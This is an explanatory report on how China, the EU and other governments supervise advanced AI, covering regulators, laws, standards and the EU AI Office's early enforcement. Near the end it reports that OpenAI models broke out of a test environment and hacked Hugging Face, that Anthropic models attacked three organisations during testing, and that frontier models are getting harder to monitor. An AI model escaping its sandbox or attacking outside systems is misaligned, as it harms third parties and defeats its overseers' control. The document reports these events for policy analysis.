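# AI safety supervision: what regulators in China and elsewhere have set up to oversee advanced AI

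## What an AI safety supervision system is

An AI safety supervision system is the set of public bodies, rules and routines through which a government oversees the companies that build advanced AI and the models they release. The phrase comes from China, where the Communist Party's leadership called for such a system in July 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and several Asian countries have set up parts of such a system, usually under other names.

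Supervision here means continuing official oversight of named companies or models by a public body with powers to obtain information, check it and act on it. That body is the supervisor, whether or not it also writes the rules. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. It excludes a minister who gives a speech about AI risk, and a research group that publishes an alarming test result but has no power to make the developer respond.

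### Supervision and its neighbours

A legislature sets duties in general terms, and a supervisor checks whether a particular company has met them for a particular model at a particular time. A country can have a fair amount of supervision without a single comprehensive AI law. As late as November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), China had no unified national AI law, and the government was promising to speed up work on one. By then, Chinese companies had spent years submitting chatbots to a regulator before launch under narrower regulations.

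Standard-setters define what counts as a proper test or an adequate safeguard, but they usually cannot enforce those definitions themselves. In September 2024 TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published its first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, described it as a roadmap or even a wishlist, with no binding force. A standard becomes enforceable when a supervisor makes meeting it a condition of release.

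Scientific evaluation means finding out what a model can do and how it fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and by design it made no policy recommendations. A supervisor needs that kind of knowledge, but also the power to demand access to a model or to tell the company to hold it back.

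Courts mostly act after harm has occurred. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to generative AI software, under which a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers have a higher duty of care when their systems are more autonomous. This approach may well make companies more careful, but nobody can claim damages for a near miss that caused no damage, whereas a supervisor can still act on it.

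The word "supervision" can also be confusing because it has two meanings. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft by legal scholars and not an enacted law, would have required developers to set up "human supervision" of their own products. The draft separately covers the state's "supervision and management" of AI activities, and here "supervision" refers only to the state's role.

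AI safety supervision is comparable to the regulation of medicines. Legislators pass a medicines act, and an agency then reviews trial data before a drug goes on sale, inspects factories, collects reports of side effects and withdraws the drug if necessary. One important difference is that an approved drug stays the same, while a developer can change an AI model within weeks and users will use it in ways that no trial covered.

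### The parts of a complete system

In rough order of operation, a complete system has these parts:

1. A public body holds a mandate to supervise, with staff and a budget to do it.
2. A rule states which models and companies the system covers, whether by computing power, ability, use or audience.
3. Before release, the developer has to file the model with the supervisor, notify it or obtain its consent.
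4. Testers from the company, the state or a third party look for dangerous abilities and dangerous failures.
5. Once the model is in use, the company reports serious incidents to the supervisor within a fixed time.
6. Technical standards set out what counts as an adequate test, safeguard or report.
7. Inspectors check the company's account against the facts, and the supervisor can order changes, impose fines or stop the service.

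These parts depend on one another. Without inspectors, regulators have to rely on companies to report their own incidents honestly. Laboratories also need a shared standard, because otherwise two of them can test the same model, each follow its own procedure correctly, and reach opposite conclusions.

### The technical terms

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images, and other firms can build it into their own products. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either general-purpose AI or "artificial general intelligence", a machine with something like the full range of human thought. The translator of the draft by Zhang and colleagues chose "general AI" because the scholars defined it by broad cognitive capabilities with multiple applications. A Chinese policy on "general AI" may therefore concern ordinary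 chatbots.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The definition moves: last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. For that reason some legislators fix the category with a number, and the number they reach for is training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training the model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. For standard language models a common rule of thumb is

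C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

Training compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what "dangerous" means. But it is only a proxy for ability, and Bengio and colleagues give a reason to think it is getting worse: improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in ability.

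Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. This limits what a supervisor's order can achieve, because a company cannot recall weights that other people have already copied the way it can switch off a service on its own servers.

An AI agent plans and carries out tasks by using software tools, such as a browser or a payment system, with limited human direction. Its errors can do immediate damage, such as deleting a database, whereas a chatbot's error at first produces only bad text. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that the third version of China's safety governance framework, which the government issued in September 2026, covers agent risks.

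Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability, and separate it from deliberate misuse. In 2024, the committee TC260 would not rule out that an AI might acquire outside resources, reproduce itself and compete with humans for control, though the China Media Project noted that this came last in a long list of more everyday risks. Scientists disagree about how likely loss of control is and when it might happen.

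### The Third Plenum's wording

The Third Plenum is a meeting of the Communist Party of China's top leaders, held about once every five years, that sets the direction of economic and social policy. The 2024 plenum adopted its resolution on 18 July. The resolution was published three days later, according to Xinhua's *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024). Half a sentence in Article 51 deals with AI. There, in the official English text of the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the leaders pledge to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

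That is a loose translation. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translated it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The idea predates July 2024. The China Media Project traces it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023.

The leaders did not specify the threats, the supervising body or its powers. Article 51 deals with public security, and the AI clause follows disaster relief, food and drug safety, biosafety and, immediately before it, cybersecurity. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the drafters meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and not the political content of chatbot answers, which the resolution covers in a separate section. This inference is reasonable, but it relies heavily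 on the order of a list.

The Party's later explanations make it less clear which risks the system is meant to address. *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a study guide from two Party publishing houses that CSIS has translated, explains why the system is necessary. The risks it names are changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasion of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. It only implies catastrophe, in a passage on the unpredictable risks of a disruptive technology. The guide is clearer about timing, rejecting "development first, governance later" and calling for the two to proceed together. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, came closer to the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss, according to Sheehan, and called for research to keep large general-purpose models controllable.

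Two years later, the government was still describing a supervision system it had yet to build. At a State Council meeting on 29 June 2026, ministers called for a "dynamically adaptive" system that sorts AI by type and level of risk, along with better rules for testing and certification, according to Wei's report for the state news agency, *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (2026).

### One word for safety and security

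The Chinese word in all these texts is *anquan*, which means both safety and security. English separates the two, though not neatly. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the prevention of harm in general, as in aviation, and says security usually implies an adversary, as in airport security. Translators from Chinese have to choose between the words, and their choices vary. The official English uses "safety" where Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) has an "AI security supervision system". The CSIS translation uses "AI safety" in the study guide's question and "AI security" in the first line of the answer.

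The choice of translation affects what a supervisor looks for. Suppose one chatbot discusses Taiwan's democratisation, a second leaks its users' medical records, hackers steal the weights of a third, and a fourth helps someone make a pathogen. An English-speaking AI safety researcher would worry most about the fourth and would probably not count the first as a safety problem. In Chinese regulatory usage, all four can be failures of *anquan*.

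Analysts disagree about how many of the meanings of "safety" Chinese supervision covers. Sheehan sees Chinese concern about extreme risks rising, first among elite scientists and then in policy. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that outsiders have overestimated how far Chinese and foreign views have converged, citing what companies must do to launch a product. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of public-facing AI services, released standards that list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Sample test questions sold as a supplement treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

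The group also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave a stock answer about government support for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some and added praise for government work. The standards themselves are stronger evidence than this test, which used only one question and three models and can't separate the effect of the standards from the companies' own caution.

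Sheehan and the China Media Project can both be right, because Sheehan was interpreting a promise about a future system, while the China Media Project was describing requirements that companies already had to meet before serving customers. Regulators had made political content, one part of *anquan*, a routine check, while catastrophic risk was starting to appear in frameworks and speeches. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the second version of TC260's framework, from September 2025, a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, but a framework does not require anyone to run tests. When a Chinese official or company calls a model *anquan*, it is useful to ask which of these risks someone checked.

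Because *anquan* is a broad word, many agencies can also claim the subject. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports a call from the Minister of State Security, whose ministry handles espionage. Specialists in the older fields doubt that their methods will work for AI. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from a state research institute for telecommunications, describes AI *anquan* as harder to test than network or data security and poorly suited to traditional management.

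### The starting point elsewhere

Outside China, some governments began by setting up testing institutes and others by legislating. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes in 2023, the year of the Bletchley Park summit, where both countries, China and the European Union signed a declaration on frontier risks. According to Sheehan, the institutes' core mission was to advance the testing of frontier systems for safety risks. Neither had the power to block a release. In February 2025 the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, so the distinction between "safety" and "security" has been shifting in English too. The European Union legislated first. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with starting dates spread over several years. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues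 still found that most risk management was voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of it a legal requirement.

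## Who supervises advanced AI in China

China has no single supervisor for advanced AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on services offered to the public, and several ministries can act on the same companies under their own laws, most of which predate today's chatbots. A standards committee, a research academy and an association of laboratories draft and advise but cannot order companies to do anything.

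| Body | Legal basis for its work on AI | What it can make a company do |
|---|---|---|
| CAC and its local offices | Cybersecurity Law; 2023 interim measures on generative AI | Undergo assessment, correct faults, suspend a service |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Telecommunications Regulations; Cybersecurity Law | Obtain a licence, meet network security duties |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybersecurity Law; the ministry's Order No. 176 | Open its systems to inspection, fix faults, pay fines |
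| Ministry of State Security | Counter-Espionage Law | Show its equipment to officers, fix faults that endanger national security |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Law on Scientific and Technological Progress; 2023 ethics review measures | Put sensitive research before an ethics committee |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning mandate from the State Council; co-issuer of the 2023 interim measures | Little directly |
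| TC260 | Standardization Law | Nothing |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | None of its own; an institute under MIIT | Nothing |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None | Nothing |

### The bodies with powers

The CAC is both a state regulator and a Party office. Its staff also serve the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and this probably gives its instructions more weight with other ministries than its formal rank would. The State Council put it in charge of online content in 2014, and the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, made it responsible for coordinating network security across government. It came to oversee generative AI because chatbots produce text for the public, which the CAC was already policing.

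Under the 2023 interim measures, officials can require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how its workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a fault or if the fault is serious. Provincial offices do much of the daily work, including the first review of a filing.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecoms and internet businesses and is also responsible for growing the AI industry. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, whose cyber bureau checks whether network operators and data processors meet their legal duties. In 2026 it extended these checks to AI models that had already completed filing. The Ministry of State Security does not routinely take part in approving models, but it gets involved when there is a question of espionage or a threat to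 critical infrastructure. Its minister wrote about advanced American models in those terms in September 2026.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the government's economic planner. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the research organisation Concordia AI, attributes the commission's influence on AI to its oversight of computing infrastructure and data policy. NDRC officials have also become the government's most frequent public speakers on AI legislation.

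The science ministry is responsible for ethics review. Under measures it issued with other departments in 2023, organisations doing sensitive research set up ethics committees, and outside experts carry out a second review of projects on a list of riskier work. The list includes models that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. Ethics review therefore covers laboratory research, whereas the interim measures exempt anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

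### The bodies that write and advise

TC260 is part of the national standards system, which the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) runs. On AI, it follows the CAC's lead. The CAC guided the work on TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), according to the preface. CAC offices judge filings against TC260's standards, so a developer who wants to launch a chatbot effectively has to meet them.

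CAICT gives MIIT in-house technical expertise. Its researchers publish studies, evaluate products and help write standards. The China AI Safety and Development Association is newer and more loosely organized. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT, presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. It gives foreign institutes a contact in China, and its members do their own research and testing, but it can't require developers to hand over their models.

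### Where the mandates overlap

Suppose a popular chatbot leaks its users' conversations. The CAC can act because it oversees personal information and the service itself. The police can act because the operator may have neglected its network security duties and whoever took the data may have committed a crime. MIIT can act if the company holds a telecoms licence. If the users include officials and the data goes to a foreign buyer, state security officers will also want to handle the case. The Cybersecurity Law makes the CAC the coordinator but leaves each of the others to supervise within its own remit, so the CAC does not necessarily have the final say.

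Agencies' work on standards overlaps as well. TC260 writes AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance, and MIIT set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), SAMR has led 29 foundational international standards, in areas including security and trustworthiness, and has coordinated 15 technical bodies on another 49 for specific sectors. It is also working with other countries on a guideline for generative AI risks such as deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which someone plants corrupt data in a model's training material.

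The science ministry was once clearly responsible for ethics review. But when the government decided to write separate measures for AI, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published the draft for comment in August 2025.

### The legal layers

The rules that these bodies apply fall into five layers, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws. For AI the main ones are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.
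2. The State Council issues administrative regulations. Its regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, touch on AI training data, but it has issued none on AI as such.
3. Ministries issue departmental rules, alone or jointly. The interim measures on generative AI, which seven bodies issued together in July 2023, belong here, as do separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots that imitate human companions.
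4. Ministries also publish opinions and guidelines. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 under which developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour.
5. Standards bodies publish technical standards, most of them voluntary, and below these come documents such as TC260's frameworks.

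Provincial and city legislatures can add regulations for their own territory, provided they stay within national law.

Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry's rule can introduce only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. Heavier penalties require a law or a State Council regulation. The interim measures therefore refer officials to the three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information for most penalties. Those laws protect networks and data, so a developer who builds a dangerous model on a secure network with lawfully obtained data might not have broken any of them.

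In an interview in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed moving algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal level, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

AI already has a small place at the highest of these levels. In October 2025 the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added Article 20 on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, and using AI in managing cybersecurity.

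Commentators disagree about whether this changes anything for developers. Zhi calls the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. AI Safety in China reads them as a policy signal that creates no new binding duty, because the drafters placed the article in the chapter on "support and promotion", which lists what the state will do. The text better supports the newsletter's reading. An article on strengthening state supervision may help a ministry that wants to write a new rule, but an inspector cannot cite it against a company.

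### Why China has no single AI law

Chinese officials and scholars call the kind of rule they have preferred *xiao kuai ling*, meaning small, quick and nimble. Ministries pick one technology that is causing trouble, write a short rule for it and revise the rule later if necessary. Zhi describes the principle as legislating first for what is urgent and what is ripe.

Zhi gives three reasons for taking this route before attempting a general law. Ministries have practice with narrow rules and have seen them solve problems. AI is used so differently across industries that a law covering all of them could end up containing only empty principles. Court cases and local experiments also produce examples that the drafters of a later national law can draw on. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University adds that regulators could reuse tools they had developed for social media, online games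 and e-commerce, which saved a great deal of time. This reuse also helps explain why so much AI supervision in China looks like the supervision of online content.

*AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the news magazine 瞭望 (*Outlook Weekly*), describes a second wave of local AI legislation after Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first regulations in 2022. By October 2026, drafts in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached a first reading, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading. All are formally about promoting the industry, but they contain more supervision than the 2022 regulations. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care, finance and justice when the person affected asks. Hangzhou's would require algorithm providers to assess their systems for fairness and explainability.

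City and provincial legislators cannot cover everything. The experts and officials whom 瞭望 interviewed want national law for liability, citizens' rights, governance across regions and international rules. Governance across regions is needed, for example, when a company in Hangzhou trains a model that users download all over the country.

### The scholars' drafts and the government's plan

Plans for a single AI law date back to at least 2023, when the State Council listed a draft in its legislative plan. It listed the draft again in 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with vaguer wording about legislation for AI's "healthy development". Meanwhile, legal scholars wrote their own versions. The two best known come from groups led by Zhang Linghan, whose draft appeared in 2024, and by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou's group proposed a dedicated national AI office and a "negative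 list" of products and services that would need a permit, with lighter duties for everything else. Caixin reported that Zhejiang University published another proposal in October 2026.

The two drafting leaders later co-wrote an article in the journal *Science* with colleagues from Alibaba and the model developer DeepSeek. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they argued for harmonising and simplifying existing rules, possibly through one consolidated law. They defended the exemptions for research and for releasing open models as good for innovation, but recommended more caution with frontier models because people could misuse open ones in extreme ways. This call for caution is notable from a DeepSeek author because the company is known for releasing its models' weights.

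The government moved back towards a general AI law in 2026. On 11 May the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on AI's healthy development. The legislature's plan, released the same day, was more tentative. It called for the relevant departments to proceed with research and drafting, with the Standing Committee to schedule a review as circumstances allowed. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman promised to speed up work on an AI law that would offer a distinctively Chinese approach to governance, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞). Officials at the same briefing presented the law alongside plans to build computing infrastructure, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026).

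Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, made the fullest statement so far at a press conference on 3 November 2026. According to Caixin, Wang said the government would review its experience of AI governance and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. It would also introduce narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin did not report when a draft would appear or which body would supervise under the law.

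According to Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026), Wang also told reporters that several safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and asked for more international coordination on vulnerability notices, early warning and response. In its review of the month's AI news, Xinhua reported only the NDRC's announcements about using AI in mines, factories and hospitals. The omission may not mean much, since a planner's press conference is mostly about growth, but anyone who read only Xinhua, the official news agency, would have missed the legislation.

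A general law would not by itself merge the supervisors. Legislators could create an office like the one in Zhou's draft, or write the present division of labour into statute, with the CAC coordinating and the others acting within their remits. Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data follow the second pattern, which would be easier for the ministries to accept.

### What the Five-Year Plan contains

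The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, sets the government's priorities for 2026 to 2030. Such plans influence budgets and officials' careers, though they are not regulations. A ministry that wants to start a supervision programme will look for a sentence in the plan to justify it.

The planners call for risk management over AI's full life cycle, with safety monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. In a working system, somebody would watch models in use for signs of trouble and alert people who could contain the damage. AI Safety in China notes that the wording closely follows remarks Xi made to the Politburo, the Party's leading body, in April 2025. The planners also want to strengthen the existing algorithm registration and security assessments.

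The previous plan referred only briefly to innovation in AI safety technology, so safety is clearly more prominent in this one. The only concrete examples of dangers are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Readers cannot tell from the plan whether monitors should look for an AI that helps to design a pathogen or one that escapes its operators' control. The effect of AI on jobs gets far more attention, with repeated calls for monitoring, retraining and employment support.

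The newsletter describes the general wording as sensible for a five-year plan, which is fair, but this wording leaves the ministries to work out the specifics. In its March 2026 report, the NDRC promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. Around the same time, Miao Wei, a former head of MIIT, proposed an emergency mechanism across departments, with regular drills.

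Nine months later, Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, was still calling for much the same measures in the People's Daily essay *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*: routine consultation between departments, joint supervision and emergency drills. Essays in the Party's newspaper often repeat settled policy, so this one is weak evidence of what is already in place, but it doesn't suggest that the ministries have set up these arrangements.

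### Whether dispersed authority works

The best argument for the Chinese arrangement is how quickly it produced rules in 2023. The CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures in April, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version in July. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to enter into force after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, because its act is a full statute with far wider coverage, but Chinese regulators had working rules for chatbots a year before the EU had any in force.

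The involvement of several ministries also seems to have improved the rules. The April draft, which the CAC issued alone, would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, a standard that no language model could meet. The NDRC and the ministries for industry and science were among the issuers of the July version, which only required providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. That version also added the exemption for models not offered to the public. Companies and academics had also objected to the draft, and the ministries did not publish their discussions, so it is unclear how much of the change came from inside government.

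Another advantage of supervision by existing ministries is their specialist staff. Police officers know how criminals use software, and telecoms officials know how networks fail. A new AI agency would have to hire such people away from the ministries or work without them.

Some of the criticism comes from within the system. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's own data and technology centre, named two weaknesses. He said there is no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of a model's safeguards. He also said coordination is too weak when AI risks cross from one supervisor's remit into another's, in fields such as data security and personal information.

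After inspecting models and services in 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau concluded that most operators still focused their protective efforts on making the model say fewer wrong things, and lacked verifiable control over outputs and data, according to National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The police have an interest in stressing what other bodies overlook, but their finding fits companies' incentives. Companies tend to work hardest on whatever they must show the regulator who lets them launch, which here is the CAC, and the CAC's list of risks begins with political content.

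It is less clear that dispersing authority among agencies caused the focus on content. That focus comes from the CAC's leading role. The CAC began as a content regulator and answers to a Party commission, so giving it every power over AI would probably increase the focus. Rivalry between ministries is harder to judge because officials rarely conduct it in public. The parallel standards committees and the shift in ethics drafting from one ministry to another could equally reflect rivalry or an orderly division of work.

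The clearest gap in supervision concerns models that companies use only internally. Suppose a company trains a model for its own engineers and finds that it can break into the control systems of power stations. The interim measures do not apply, because the public cannot use the model. If the science ministry's list covered the project, an ethics committee should have reviewed it, but that committee is normally the company's own. Police can inspect the company's network security, and state security officers can step in once they see a threat to the country. None of these bodies has the express task of deciding whether the model is too dangerous to keep running. Chinese officials could probably use their informal influence over the company to stop the project, but they would first have to learn of it, and none of these rules clearly requires the company to report a dangerous ability.

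### Catastrophic risk in the mandates

Catastrophic risk from AI gets more attention at the top and bottom of the Chinese system than in between. Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it there. MIIT's minister had used similar words about human control in March.

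TC260's frameworks rank lowest. The Straits Times reports that the second version added a principle of preventing loss of control, which a later commentary on the CAC's website explained as a guard against threats to human survival. In the preface to the third version, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may fail to foresee or control the speed and direction of its development. This is a strong warning from a technical committee under official guidance, but the document is not binding.

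The agent guidelines of May 2026 come closest to addressing loss of control of advanced AI. They list "operational loss of control" among the security risks, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions under the guidelines. This is a practical concern about everyday agent errors, but it may be a useful start on the larger one. The interim measures of 2023, which determine whether a chatbot may stay online, contain no provision on loss of control. A CAC official who wanted to stop a model for that reason would have to rely on the measures' general language about national security and the public interest.

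## Who supervises advanced AI outside China

Few governments outside China have binding powers over frontier AI developers. The European Commission has them, South Korea's science ministry has narrower ones, and a few American states have begun to collect reports from developers and can take them to court. The better-known AI safety institutes in London and Washington can test models only with the companies' consent. International bodies have no legal authority over developers.

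### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office is the closest thing outside China to a dedicated supervisor of advanced AI. It is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The AI Act makes the Commission the sole supervisor of general-purpose models, and the Commission assigns that work to the Office. A company that offers a model in all 27 member states therefore answers to one authority about that model, whereas in China four bodies could each open a case over a chatbot that leaks data.

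The Office's remit includes loss of control, which the Chinese rules for chatbots leave out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address, along with chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

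Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, including a duty to notify the Office when they knew they were building one of the most advanced models. For the first year, the Office could only talk to developers. The European Commission says the Office's staff held "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies about how they assessed and reduced risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) adds that it can require a developer to take a model off the market.

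The EU's AI Office is the only authority that supervises models, but it shares supervision of the products built on them with other authorities. If OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. A French authority would supervise a tutoring service that a start-up in Lyon built on the same model. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI used by EU institutions.

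The national part of this arrangement is behind schedule. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a single contact point for market supervision, but only eight had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to Yicai, citing the European Parliament's think tank. A country without a contact point may still have a supervisor, but the gap suggests that a complaint about the Lyon tutoring service, or a similar service elsewhere, could take a while to reach somebody who can act on it.

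### The Office's advisers and staff

The AI Act sets up bodies to advise the Office. Representatives of the member states sit on the AI Board, which coordinates national authorities, and companies, academics and civil society groups sit on an Advisory Forum. The Scientific Panel is the most important adviser on supervising frontier models. The Commission appointed it in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

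The panel has 60 experts, no more than three of them from any one country, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and Yoshua Bengio is a member. They advise on which models count as the most advanced and how to evaluate them. They can also formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, so it doesn't rely only on companies to report their own risks. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. A month later, the Commission's list of independent experts still included Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom the Office had by then appointed as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The list may be out of date.

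It is difficult to establish how many of the Office's staff work on supervision. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units, but some of those units promote robotics or AI in health care. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament in a reply that the Office had over 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. Days before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use them at 36 people.

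Politis has the most useful figure because it covers both units that enforce the law, one for frontier risks and one for regulation and compliance. Together they had 71 people in the summer of 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, described an expansion by 38 people as though it were already happening. This may well be the same recruitment, in which case most of the new staff had not yet joined.

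How many staff the EU AI Office needs depends on how much of the work it does itself. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted well over 100 responsibilities in the Office's mandate. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the European think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. The Commission could reply that a small staff is enough to check the results because the AI Act makes companies do most of the testing and paperwork.

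Pour Demain and other groups criticised that point in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the letter asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories campaign for strict enforcement and could be expected to ask for more staff, but their argument is good because 71 people can read many self-assessments and rerun very few of them.

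### The Office's first cases

The Office used its new powers within a month. On 24 August 2026 it sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen told the news outlet Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but would not say which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

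In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Its competitor Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had attacked three organisations during testing. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post and called on the EU's AI Office to use its powers more actively.

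In October the European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a spokesperson's summary relayed by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Officially, it was still assessing the replies.

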